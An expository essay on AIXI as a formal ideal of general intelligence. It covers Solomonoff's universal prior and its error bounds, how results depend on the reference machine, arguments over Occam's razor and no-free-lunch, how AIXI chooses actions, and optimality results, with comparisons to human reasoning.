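# AIXI as a benchmark for general intelligence, and how human thinking compares

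## What AIXI is and the ideas it rests on

AIXI (pronounced "AYE-ksee") is a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent, introduced by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it. At every step, AIXI takes all the computer programs that would have produced exactly what it has observed so far and treats each one as a possible explanation of the world. It gives shorter programs more weight. For every course of action open to it, AIXI calculates how much reward would follow if each program were the true one, averages those figures by weight, and takes the action with the highest average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* compares it to an ideal scientist who narrows down the possible worlds as data come in, and who also has to act.

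Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to weigh infinitely many programs, and no computer can do that calculation exactly, however fast it runs.

### Why define intelligence by a machine that nobody can build

Hutter's case for such a definition in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) starts with a thought experiment about unlimited computing power. It would make perfect chess trivial, since a program could search every possible game to its end, but it wouldn't be enough for driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has stated those problems precisely enough for a program to start on them. On this view, artificial intelligence lacked a precise statement of its problem, and AIXI is a proposal for one. Hutter added in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that the lack of an agreed definition had led to circular arguments and held up progress. A formal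 definition would let researchers compare approaches, even if it left out some things, perhaps consciousness.

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses a comparison with randomness to answer the objection that a definition of intelligence should help people measure it. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity of any kind. They cannot check for every regularity, so they check for many and accept that they may miss a deeper pattern. If they had defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. The comparison is a good reason to keep definitions and tests separate, but it gives less support to AIXI as the right definition. Mathematicians trust their definition of randomness partly because differently worded versions turn out to be equivalent, and there is no comparable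 agreement among definitions of intelligence.

The definition also assumes that intelligence serves goals. Hutter argued in 2003 that most if not all known facets of intelligence amount to maximising some measure of success. Legg and Hutter reached a similar view by distilling ten definitions of human intelligence from psychology into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They had chosen those ten because they saw a similar perspective in them, so the selection explains some of the agreement.

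### The agent and its environment

In the formal framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number indicating how good the agent's current situation is. The observation and reward together are called a percept. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history.

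Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game. In each round the house tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses whether zero, one or two heads will come up. A correct guess wins both coins. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward is one dollar or nothing. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each other result a quarter of the time, so the best policy is to always guess one, which earns an average of 50 cents a round. If each coin lands heads more than two times in three, guessing two heads pays more. A player who does not know whether the coins are fair should keep count, and switch guesses if one side comes up much more often than the other. AIXI faces a more general version of this problem, since it starts without knowing which environment it is in.

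The reward conveys the goal to the agent. People can explain a task to one another in words, but trainers cannot explain one to a dog, so they reward the behaviour they want. Legg and Hutter extend this method to agents of every kind. Rewards can be rare. In chess, the environment might return +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 after every other move.

The framework does not depend on how the agent works inside. The policy could belong to a computer program or, in Legg and Hutter's example, to a person pressing buttons on a keyboard, so we can compare people with AIXI. Whether people really maximise a reward is a separate question. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, no assignment of numbers to the drinks can reproduce those preferences. This is a counterexample to the claim in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) that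 anyone with preferences between outcomes must have some inbuilt reward function, possibly a complex one. Experimenters can avoid the difficulty by setting the reward themselves, in money or points, and measuring how much people collect.

### Programs, computability and complexity

AIXI's explanations of the world are programs, and the precise notion of a program that the theory needs comes from Turing's 1936 paper *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. A Turing machine is an imaginary device with an endless tape and a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time. A finite table of rules determines what the head writes, which way it moves and what state the machine enters next. Turing used these machines to prove that no general procedure can decide every statement of first-order logic (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Turing Machines*).

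A Turing machine is simple, but according to the Church-Turing thesis, it can compute anything that a person could compute by following a fixed procedure. The thesis has no proof, because "fixed procedure" is an informal idea. Rathmanner and Hutter note as evidence for it that all serious attempts to make the idea precise have led to the same class of problems.

A universal Turing machine can read a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and imitate it. An ordinary computer works the same way, with fixed hardware and changeable programs. A program is a string of bits that a universal machine runs, and its length is the number of bits.

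AIXI considers only computable environments, but these can involve chance. An environment is computable if some program can calculate its probabilities. Tossing a fair coin meets this condition because the rule is simply that heads and tails are equally likely, even though a typical endless sequence of tosses is not itself computable, meaning that no program prints it. Legg and Hutter see no current evidence that the physical universe falls outside the class of computable environments.

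The length of programs also gives a measure of how simple something is. Fix one universal machine U, the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

A string that repeats "01" a million times is two million bits long, but a program amounting to "print 01 a million times" needs perhaps a few hundred bits. A record of a million coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, is half as long, yet its shortest program almost certainly runs to about a million bits, because it has to contain the record itself. There are too few short programs to print most such records. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−20) programs that are more than 20 bits shorter than that, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one in a million of the possible records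 has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the record.

The measure depends on the reference machine, but the effect is bounded. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs once it has an interpreter for them, so changing machines adds at most the length of the interpreter to the complexity of any string. This difference hardly matters for long strings, but it can change which of two short strings counts as simpler. For any string, someone could also design a machine that prints it from a one-bit program. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that such a machine would have the string built into it, and that the reference machine should be a "natural" one, but they concede that no rigorous definition of "natural" exists. No program can compute K(x) for every string, so in practice people can only estimate it.

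### Prior, posterior and Bayes' rule

AIXI also has to decide how far to believe each explanation, and for this it uses ordinary probability. A prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in. A posterior is its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(data)

P(data) is the sum, over all the hypotheses, of each one's prior multiplied by the probability it gives to the data.

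Suppose a box prints zeros and ones, and it either alternates, starting with 0, or tosses a fair coin for each symbol. Alternating boxes are rare, so the first hypothesis gets a prior of 1% and the second 99%. The box prints 0101010101. An alternating box was certain to print this, while a coin-tossing box had one chance in 1,024, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of the alternating hypothesis from 1% to about 91%. Averaging the two hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posteriors, gives a probability of about 96% that the next symbol is 0. If a 1 appears instead, the probability of the alternating hypothesis drops to zero and stays there. AIXI learns in the same way, but it considers every program as a hypothesis instead of just two.

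Two people can apply the rule correctly and still disagree. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine Fred and Scott drawing balls from the same urn and putting each one back. Fred draws 50 white and 20 black, and Scott draws 30 white and 40 black. Fred will estimate the ratio of white to black at about 5 to 2, and Scott at about 3 to 4. Each belief is right given the balls he drew. So a human belief that differs from an ideal agent's is a sign of bad reasoning only if the two had the same evidence and the same prior.

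Bayes' rule determines how to update a prior on evidence, but not how to choose the prior. A common type of intelligence-test question, discussed by Legg and Hutter, shows why that choice matters. Asked what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. But the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also yields 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. Both rules fit the data equally well, and people choose 10 because they favour the simpler one, a preference known as Occam's razor. AIXI builds in the same preference with a prior that halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length.

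### How the theory came about

Ray Solomonoff first described this way of setting a prior at a Caltech conference in 1960, according to History of Information's *Solomonoff Begins Algorithmic Information Theory*. Solomonoff (1964), *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, based the prior probability of a sequence on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print it, and its abstract warned that the paper contained few rigorous results. Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the same measure of complexity soon afterwards. Solomonoff had developed it for inductive reasoning, while Kolmogorov wanted it for the study of randomness and information, according to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*. Solomonoff's theory was only about prediction. Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, combined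 it with sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing actions whose effects unfold over time, to define the agent now called AIXI. Hutter (2005), *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gave a full treatment, and Legg and Hutter turned the theory into a measure of intelligence in 2007. The current textbook is Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Hutter, Quarel and Catt describe it as both a prequel and a sequel to the 2005 book, because it teaches the background more gently and adds two decades of results and several programs that approximate AIXI.

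### Three meanings of "benchmark"

Writers on AIXI often call it a benchmark or a "gold standard". Solomonoff applied the second phrase to the underlying theory of prediction in 1997, and Google DeepMind's *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies it to AIXI itself. These terms can refer to an ideal to aim for, a limit on performance, or a way of scoring, and each meaning leads to a different question about people. Rubik's cube, an example used by Rathmanner and Hutter, illustrates all three. Any position can be solved in at most 20 moves. The shortest solution is an ideal because a solver can try to find it, and a limit because no method can guarantee to beat it. Counting the moves a solver takes gives a score.

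AIXI is an ideal to reason towards, so we can ask whether human thinking resembles a rough version of it, and whether people would think better if the resemblance were closer. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that perfect updating of beliefs is unrealistic as a description of human reasoning, because information arrives continuously and emotions interfere, but they still regard it as the goal for anyone who wants to be fully rational. They compare this to chess, where the perfect method is to search every line of play. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used a much smaller search with rules of thumb for judging positions. The example also shows that the best method with unlimited computation can be poor advice for a thinker with very little of it. A human player who tried to copy the full search in the time available would lose to one who looked hard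 at three promising moves.

AIXI sets an upper limit on how well any agent can do on average across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. The question here is how far below that limit people fall, and in which respects. The limit applies to the success an agent could expect given its evidence, so a lucky agent can always beat it in a single case. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a stranger points to $10 notes one after another and asks "Yes or no?", handing over the note whenever the player says yes. By the thirteenth round any sensible player says yes, and the stranger then shoots the player. Someone who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. An agent with prior knowledge of its environment can also beat the limit. AIXI begins with essentially no information about our world, and Hutter remarked in 2012 that a robot with an AIXI brain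 would need a teacher at first, or it would run out of battery. Human infants need care too, but they start with senses and reflexes that suit the place they are born into.

The third meaning is a yardstick that yields a number. Legg and Hutter's measure adds up an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, again with more weight on the simpler ones. An IQ score cannot serve as this kind of yardstick because it only places a person relative to other people. Legg and Hutter left open what people would score on their measure. They expected humans to do well in extremely simple environments. They were unsure about more complex ones, since much of the brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses, and they thought some machine learning algorithms might even outperform humans there. Only experiments could settle the question, and an experiment can use only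 a finite sample of environments, so the result will depend partly on which ones the experimenters pick.

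## Predicting any computable sequence

AIXI takes its model of the world from Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which covers a simpler situation. A learner watches a sequence of 0s and 1s that it cannot affect. The symbols arrive one at a time, and before each one the learner states the probability of a 0 and of a 1. Many tasks that look different fit this form. Rathmanner and Hutter, for example, turn classification into prediction by listing the earlier items with their labels, putting the new item at the end, and asking what comes next.

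### The universal prior

Solomonoff's universal prior M gives a probability to every finite sequence x:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

The programs run on the reference machine, which in this theory prints its output from left to right and never erases anything. The sum leaves out any program that adds bits to the end of a shorter one whose output already begins with x.

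If each bit of a program is chosen by a coin toss, the chance of producing a particular program of length l is 2^(−l). M(x) is therefore the chance that a universal machine, given coin tosses as input, prints something that begins with x, and sequences with short programs come up more often.

After seeing the sequence x, the learner assigns probability M(xb) / M(x) to the next symbol being b, where xb means x followed by b.

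Suppose the sequence so far is 0101010101, and only three programs print output that begins this way, though the real sum runs over infinitely many. The three programs are 4, 9 and 12 bits long, and the symbols they print next are 0, 1 and 0. Their weights are 2^(−4), 2^(−9) and 2^(−12), or 256/4,096, 8/4,096 and 1/4,096. So M(x) is 265/4,096 and M(x0) is 257/4,096, and the probability that the next symbol is 0 is 257/265, or about 0.97. A 0 would rule out the 9-bit program, while a 1 would rule out the other two, so the 9-bit program's output would determine every later prediction.

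The real sum also includes programs that print x and then nothing more. These count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1), so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than one. Mathematicians call such an assignment a semimeasure. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, treats this as a problem for anyone who thinks rational beliefs must obey the laws of probability, because a person whose beliefs break those laws will accept bets that together are sure to lose money. Solomonoff dealt with this by rescaling the two probabilities so that they add up to one.

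Each program in the sum prints a definite sequence, but M can still learn to predict the probabilities of coin tosses. Some programs consist of an instruction to copy, followed by the data to copy. After any run of tosses, one such program continues with 0 and another of the same length continues with 1, so together they give each symbol a probability of one half. If the tosses have no pattern that would allow a shorter program, these copying programs contribute most of the sum. For a biased coin, the main contribution comes from programs that use a code with fewer bits for the more common symbol. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that M agrees, up to a constant factor, with a weighted average over all computable environments, including those that involve chance.

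### How much error the learner can make

In 1978, 14 years after the theory appeared, Solomonoff proved that M's predictions approach the correct ones whenever a computable process generates the data. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the key result in favour of using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

The proof is easiest for a sequence without any randomness, such as the binary digits of π. Let K be the length of the shortest program that prints the whole sequence. However many symbols have arrived, that program's output begins with them, so it always contributes at least 2^(−K) to the sum:

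M(x₁…xₙ) ≥ 2^(−K)

M(x₁…xₙ) is also the product of the probabilities that M gave each symbol just before it arrived. This product can only shrink as the sequence grows, but it never falls below 2^(−K). The probabilities must therefore approach one, so the learner eventually predicts each correct symbol with near certainty.

Logarithms turn the product into a sum and give a figure for the total error. The sum of −ln M(xₜ | earlier symbols) over all steps is at most K ln 2. For any probability a, the squared error (1 − a)² is at most −½ ln a. Hutter applies this inequality at every step to get:

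sum over all t of (1 − M(xₜ | earlier symbols))² ≤ ½ K ln 2

For a random source, the learner should match the source's true probabilities, which mathematicians write as μ. K(μ) is now the length of the shortest program that calculates those probabilities. Given that program, a universal machine can turn further coin tosses into a random sample from μ. The chance that the tosses begin with exactly that program is 2^(−K(μ)), so up to a constant factor:

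M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x)

This property is called dominance, and M has it for every computable source at once. It follows that the logarithm of μ(x)/M(x) is never more than K(μ) ln 2, plus a constant. The average of this logarithm splits into one term for each step, which measures how far M's prediction diverges from the true probabilities. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives the limit on the total divergence in a general form, as the logarithm of one over the weight of the true source. At each step the divergence is at least twice the squared difference between M's probability of a 1 and the true one. Adding up the steps gives Solomonoff's bound:

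total expected squared error ≤ ½ K(μ) ln 2 + a constant

For a source with a complexity of 100 bits, the total squared error over an endless sequence is therefore at most about 35. Some versions of the bound are twice as large because they sum the squared errors for both symbols instead of one.

If the sequence has no randomness, we can also count wrong guesses. Whenever the learner guesses the more probable symbol and is wrong, the symbol that arrived had a probability of at most one half, so the product above falls by at least half. The product can halve at most 100 times before it reaches 2^(−100), so the learner makes at most 100 wrong guesses. This holds even for sequences that would look like noise to a person. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of every 74th binary digit of π, a sequence that has a short program but would be very hard for a human to recognise.

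When the source is random, the learner never stops making mistakes, because even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities makes them. Hutter bounds the number of extra mistakes. If the informed forecaster expects to make L mistakes, a learner using M expects at most 2K ln 2 + 2√(L K ln 2) more, where K is the complexity of the source in bits. Suppose a coin lands on 1 nine times in ten and has a complexity of 100 bits. Over 100,000 tosses, the informed forecaster always guesses 1 and expects 10,000 mistakes, and the learner expects at most about 1,800 more. Over ten million tosses, the informed forecaster expects a million mistakes and the learner at most about 17,000 more, so the bound on extra mistakes falls from 18% of the forecaster's total to under 2%.

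### When the errors fall

The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur, as Hutter notes in *Sequential Predictions Based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2005). With a total of 35, M's probability can differ from the true one by more than 0.1 on at most about 3,500 occasions, on average.

The learner's mistakes can come very late. For example, a source might print a million 0s and then the binary digits of π. Because "one million" is quick to describe, the shortest program for this source is only slightly longer than the one for π alone, and the error bound is only slightly higher. A learner could therefore predict the first million digits correctly and still make nearly all its mistakes afterward. It also cannot tell how many more errors the bound allows, because it does not know the complexity of the source.

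After n 1s in a row, M predicts a change to 0 with probability roughly 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the complexity of n. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that a 0 is therefore more probable after 1,000,000 1s than after 982,093, because the round number has a shorter description. They defend this by arguing that simple numbers occur more often in nature and technology. They add that both probabilities are tiny, and that anyone unsure of the exact count would average over the possible counts, which smooths out the peaks. The defence is reasonable, but the behaviour is not an obvious consequence of preferring simple explanations.

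A different bound is more useful once the learner has seen some data. It replaces the complexity of the source with its complexity given those data, plus a small term that depends on the number of symbols seen so far. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate it with a source that sends the same picture repeatedly. If the picture takes a million bits to describe, the original bound allows a number of errors proportional to a million. After the picture has been sent once in full, a very short program can copy it, and the new bound allows hardly any further errors. But if future data will be nothing like past data, the data so far do not help and the bound stays high.

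All these results assume that a computable process generates the data. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes another guarantee that needs no assumption about the source. It uses log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability a forecaster gave to the symbol that arrived, so a probability of one half gives a loss of one bit. For any computable forecaster with weight w in the mixture, the mixture's total log loss on every sequence exceeds that forecaster's by at most −log₂ w. This again follows from dominance, with a one-line proof.

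This result makes precise the idea that M is an upper limit. If a program could reproduce the way a person forecasts, that person could never beat M by more than a fixed number of bits, however many predictions they made. That number might be very large, because the program would have to contain everything the person knew at the start.

### Dependence on the reference machine

Every probability in this theory depends on the choice of reference machine. The invariance theorem limits the effect. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that for every sequence x:

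|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The constant c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters that let each machine run the other's programs. By the same reasoning, M on machine U is at least 2^(−c) times M on machine V. Using U instead of V therefore adds at most c bits to the complexity of any source and at most ½ c ln 2 to the total squared error.

But c can exceed the amount of data a learner sees. If c is a million bits and the learner sees 100,000 symbols, the theorem allows an extra squared error of about 347,000. The squared error at each step is at most 1, so even the worst possible forecaster would stay within that limit. Sterkenburg adds that the theorem is reassuring only about machines fixed in advance. Once the data is in, someone can pick two machines that differ on it by any amount.

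Neth connects this to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle. Call an emerald "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has observed it yet. All the emeralds seen so far are both green and grue, but the next one would be green under the first description and blue under the second. Which description is simpler depends on the language. "Green" is simpler in English, but in a language where "grue" is a basic word, "green" needs the longer definition. The same is true of programming languages. A program that prints 0s forever is shorter in Python than one that prints ten 0s and then 1s, but on a "gruesome" universal machine the order is reversed. After ten 0s, a learner with that machine may well expect a 1.

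Defenders reply that the predictions from any two universal machines converge as the data grow, and Neth accepts that this happens with probability one. There are exceptional sequences on which the predictions never agree, but Neth does not object to these, since results of this kind generally allow for exceptions. However, the convergence theorem gives no reason to prefer green to grue after a finite number of emeralds.

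This reply also conflicts with how defenders answer the objection that nobody can compute M, which is to say that people can use computable approximations. Every computable forecaster gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different ones. Neth argues that such approximations lose the guarantee of long-run agreement that holds for the uncomputable version, and that more shared evidence may even have a positive probability of driving them towards complete disagreement. Defenders could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but then they would be assuming more about the world than that it is computable.

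According to *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016), Solomonoff long regarded the dependence on the machine as a serious flaw and looked for an objective machine, but later accepted the choice as a way of putting prior information into the theory. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to construct a version that did not depend on the machine, and concluded that nobody could remove the dependence completely.

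Sterkenburg observes that for any forecasting method a computer can run, someone could choose a universal machine and a limit on computing time that would make the method count as an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal, M. Saying that a person or a program approximates M therefore means little until someone has chosen the machine on independent grounds.

### Whether the theory justifies Occam's razor

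Sterkenburg finds an argument for Occam's razor suggested in many writings on the subject, and sets it out in two steps. The first is that predictors of M's type favour simple sequences, meaning those with short programs. The second is that these predictors are reliable in essentially every case. The conclusion is that a preference for simplicity makes a predictor reliable. If the argument is sound, Occam's razor is a theorem rather than just a habit, and people who want to predict well should favour simplicity.

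"Essentially every case" means every case in which the source is effective, a slightly weaker condition than being computable. A source is effective if a program can compute ever-closer approximations of its probabilities from below, even if there is no way to tell how close they are. Sterkenburg then uses a theorem that Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Hutter published in 2013. By this theorem, the predictors defined by program length are exactly the Bayesian mixtures that give some weight to every effective source and none to anything else, provided that the weights are themselves effective. Choosing a universal machine is therefore equivalent to choosing the weights.

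This lets us restate the argument without mentioning simplicity. These predictors assume that the source is effective, and they are reliable if it is. Sterkenburg concludes that the argument yields only what it assumes. Any Bayesian mixture over a list of sources is reliable when the true source is on the list, whatever else the list contains and however the mixture weights the sources.

The derivation of the error bound confirms this, because it assumes only that the true source has some positive weight. If the weights of the thousand simplest sources were a million times smaller, the bound on the total squared error for those sources would rise by about 7, and the predictions would still converge. Weighting by simplicity speeds up learning when the source is simple, but whether sources usually are simple is an empirical question. Some preference is unavoidable, because infinitely many weights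 cannot add up to one unless they shrink along the list, but that does not explain why short programs should come first.

Applying Occam's razor literally can make predictions worse. Hutter studied a predictor that keeps only the shortest program consistent with the data. For computable sequences without randomness, its predictions still converge, although the proof does not guarantee that they converge quickly. When the source is random, they can fail to converge. M succeeds in those cases because it averages over all the programs consistent with the data.

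Sterkenburg's criticism applies only to this argument for the razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a later paper in which Sterkenburg defends another argument, from statistical learning theory, which does not assume that the true or best hypothesis is simple. The 2016 article also suggested a better use for computability, which is to assume it of forecasters instead of the world. If every possible forecasting method is effective, then M would do about as well as any of them. Sterkenburg's *Universal prediction* (2018) concludes that this fails too, because M's own predictions are not effective, so M is not one of the methods it was supposed to equal. This defeats M as a method but does less damage to it as a benchmark, since a standard for judging computable forecasters does not have to be computable itself.

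### No free lunch

According to the "no free lunch" theorems in machine learning, all learning algorithms do equally well on average over all possible data sets, which appears to make universal prediction impossible. For example, only two binary sequences of eleven symbols begin with 0101010101, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. If both count equally, a learner is right half the time whether it guesses 0 or 1. The same is true after every other beginning.

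Rathmanner and Hutter reply that it is absurd to count all data sets equally. After seeing nothing but black ravens, nobody thinks that the next one is just as likely to be white. They add that everyone, scientists included, relies on a bias towards simplicity and structure, and that experience shows general learning to be possible. This justification is open to David Hume's objection that an argument from past success assumes that the future will resemble the past. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that critics have made this objection to a similar assumption in machine learning.

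A better reply is that someone who counts every sequence equally is in effect certain that a fair coin produces each symbol, in which case no learner could do better than chance. M also includes the fair-coin hypothesis. If the instruction to copy its input takes 20 bits, M's total log loss on any sequence is at most 20 bits more than that of a forecaster who always says 50%. A learner using M therefore loses very little if the world has no pattern, and may gain a great deal if it has one. This gives the learner a reason to bet on structure without already believing in it, but the learner still needs a reference machine to determine which structures to bet on first.

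The theorems still apply to learners that can be built. Sterkenburg argues that every computable learning method has restrictive assumptions built in, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others. On this view, the advice to approximate M is little more than advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible, and designers would do better to ask what their method assumes and when those assumptions are appropriate.

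### Deriving the predictor from principles

In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) set conditions on how an agent should behave and show that only Solomonoff's predictor meets them. This defends the theory without starting from a preference for simplicity. In their set-up, a program on the reference machine produces a binary sequence, and the agent guesses by choosing a program of its own. The agent's reward depends on both programs.

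They impose four conditions:

- **Computability:** the agent must make its guess in the form of a program.
- **Rationality:** its choices between bets must be consistent. If it accepts each of two bets, for instance, it must accept both together, and it must never turn down a bet that is certain to pay.
- **Indifference:** before any data arrive, its choice between programs may depend only on their lengths and on the rewards.
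- **Time consistency:** it must not change its choice when a new observation agrees with what its program printed and the rewards are the same.

Rationality implies that the agent acts as if it had assigned probabilities to the possibilities, and computability means that those possibilities are programs. Indifference sets the starting probabilities, and time consistency requires the agent to update them by Bayes' rule. Sunehag and Hutter note that all four conditions are necessary. Without the rationality condition, for example, an agent could always choose the same very short program, and without the indifference condition it could start from any beliefs.

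Indifference is the condition that produces the preference for short programs, and it is also the easiest to dispute. An indifferent agent's beliefs depend on how the possibilities are encoded. Sunehag and Hutter illustrate this with a box that contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. Suppose a code uses its first bit to separate fruit from vegetables and a second bit to separate apples from oranges. An agent that is indifferent about each bit gives the carrot a probability of one half and each fruit a quarter. If the code instead has a separate letter for each object, the indifferent agent gives each a probability of one third.

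M starts from fair coin tosses and ends up favouring short descriptions. Rathmanner and Hutter see this link between indifference and simplicity as a fundamental justification for Occam's razor. Sterkenburg notes, however, that many other computable ways of generating the random input lead to the same class of predictors, and with those the link between probability and program length is less clear.

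Sunehag and Hutter narrow the choice of code by requiring a universal one, whose weights are never less than a positive constant times the weights any other computable code would give. This rules out codes that give some computable possibility no weight. It still admits the gruesome machines along with the natural ones, because the constant can be arbitrarily small.

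## Choosing actions with a universal predictor

Solomonoff's learner only observes a sequence. An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so AIXI's programs take those actions as an extra input. Each program q reads the actions one at a time and prints a percept after each one, which may depend only on the actions so far. As before, each program has a weight of 2^(−length(q)).

Hutter defines AIXI's action at step k as follows:

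aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q : q(a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ) 2^(−length(q))

Here a is an action, e is a percept, r is the reward in that percept, and m is the last step whose reward counts. The parentheses after each "max" and "Σ" show which actions, percepts or programs it covers. "Arg max" means the action that gives the largest value. Everything before step k is the history that actually occurred.

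### Reading the equation from the inside out

The sum at the far right adds up the weights of all programs that would print a given sequence of percepts in response to a given sequence of actions, from the first step to step m. Both sequences begin with the real history, so a program that would have printed anything else in the past contributes nothing. AIXI needs no other learning rule, because each new percept removes the programs that failed to predict it.

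The equation then multiplies this total weight by the rewards from step k to step m. Dividing by the weight of all programs that fit the history would turn the weights into probabilities, but it would not change the choice because the divisor is the same for every action.

The alternating sums and maxima work backwards from step m. For each possible last action, the sum over percepts gives the expected reward, and the maximum picks the best action. One step earlier, the next sum averages those best values over the percepts that might arrive, the next maximum picks the best action there, and so on back to the present. The order matters because the agent will see each percept before it chooses its next action, so its plan can depend on what it sees.

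Hutter gives an equivalent form that is easier to picture. AIXI runs every policy that agrees with its past actions against every program that fits the history. For each policy, it adds up the rewards, multiplying each reward by the weight of the program that produced it. It then takes the next action of the policy with the highest total.

AIXI maximises the sum of future rewards, not just the next one. In a series of chess games with a reward only for each win, an agent that maximised only the next reward would play very badly. Hutter adds that such an agent would still play badly if the rewards also depended on the pieces on the board.

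### Two levers

A two-lever example shows how exploration follows from the equation. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. There is a 0.2 probability that the right lever always gives 1; otherwise it always gives 0. Program lengths could produce these probabilities. If only two programs fit the history, and the one in which the right lever gives 1 is two bits longer, it has a quarter of the other's weight and so a probability of 0.2.

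With one step left, the left lever is worth 0.5 and the right lever 0.2, so AIXI pulls the left one. With ten steps left, pulling left every time is worth 5. The alternative is to try the right lever once and then use whichever lever is better:

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (0 + 9 × 0.5) = 2 + 3.6 = 5.6

AIXI therefore tries the right lever. Trying it is better only because the agent can react to what happens. If the agent had to fix all ten pulls in advance, each pull on the right would be worth only 0.2 on average, and the best plan would be to pull left ten times.

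With n steps left, trying the right lever is worth 0.6n − 0.4 and ignoring it is worth 0.5n. Trying it is better when more than four steps remain, and the two are equal at exactly four. The advantage of trying it shrinks by 0.1 with every step AIXI waits, so if AIXI explores here, it does so immediately.

AIXI explores without added curiosity or a preset rate of experimentation, but only as much as its prior justifies. If the probability that the right lever gives a reward were 0.02, trying it would be worthwhile only with more than 49 steps left, so an agent with ten steps would never learn whether it does.

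### How far ahead rewards count

The example also depends on the horizon, which is how far ahead rewards count. Hutter called the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrary element in the model. If the agent's lifetime is known, the horizon m can be its last step, but people often decide how long to run an agent by how well it does. One alternative is to multiply each reward by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. This keeps the total finite but introduces a time scale of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps if γ is 0.99. Another is to let the horizon grow in proportion to the agent's age.

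Removing the horizon altogether can leave an agent with no reward. Hutter imagines an agent that earns l days of holiday by working for √l days in a row, with a reward of 1 for each day of holiday and 0 for each day of work. An agent with 110 days to live should work for ten days and then take 100 days off, because alternating two days of work with four days off would give it a holiday on only about two thirds of its days. The longer the agent lives, the longer it should work first. An agent with no last day can always do better by postponing the holiday, so it works forever and its total reward is zero. This happens even if the agent knows exactly how its environment works, so the problem is the goal, not how AIXI learns.

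### No agent is best everywhere

In 2003 Hutter expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", meaning that no other program could learn or solve problems significantly faster. The bounds on prediction errors made this plausible, but two of his own examples show that no similar bound can hold for agents.

In two environments, the agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, or to "hell", where every later reward is 0. The environments differ only in which action leads where. Nothing the agent has seen can help it choose, and it cannot leave afterward, so any fixed first action leads to hell in one of them.

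The other example resembles a combination lock. One of N actions always earns a reward of 1, and the rest earn nothing. Each failure rules out only one action, so whatever order the agent tries them in, some lock will open only on its last attempt. If the correct action takes 20 bits to describe, the agent can fail about a million times. A predictor would make at most about 20 wrong guesses on a deterministic sequence of the same complexity, because it sees the right answer after every mistake.

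Hutter points out that these difficulties would affect any agent that starts without knowing its environment. Because of them, "optimal" must mean something weaker than success in every environment, but they do not show that another agent is better than AIXI.

### Pareto optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal and called this a necessary condition for an optimal agent. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

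To prove this, suppose that policy B did at least as well as policy A in every environment and better in some. The two policies must choose different actions after some history that both could produce. One possible environment first outputs the percepts from that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's next action is the one A would take, and 0 forever otherwise. A does better than B in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if A is not, because its program only needs to contain a finite list of percepts and one action.

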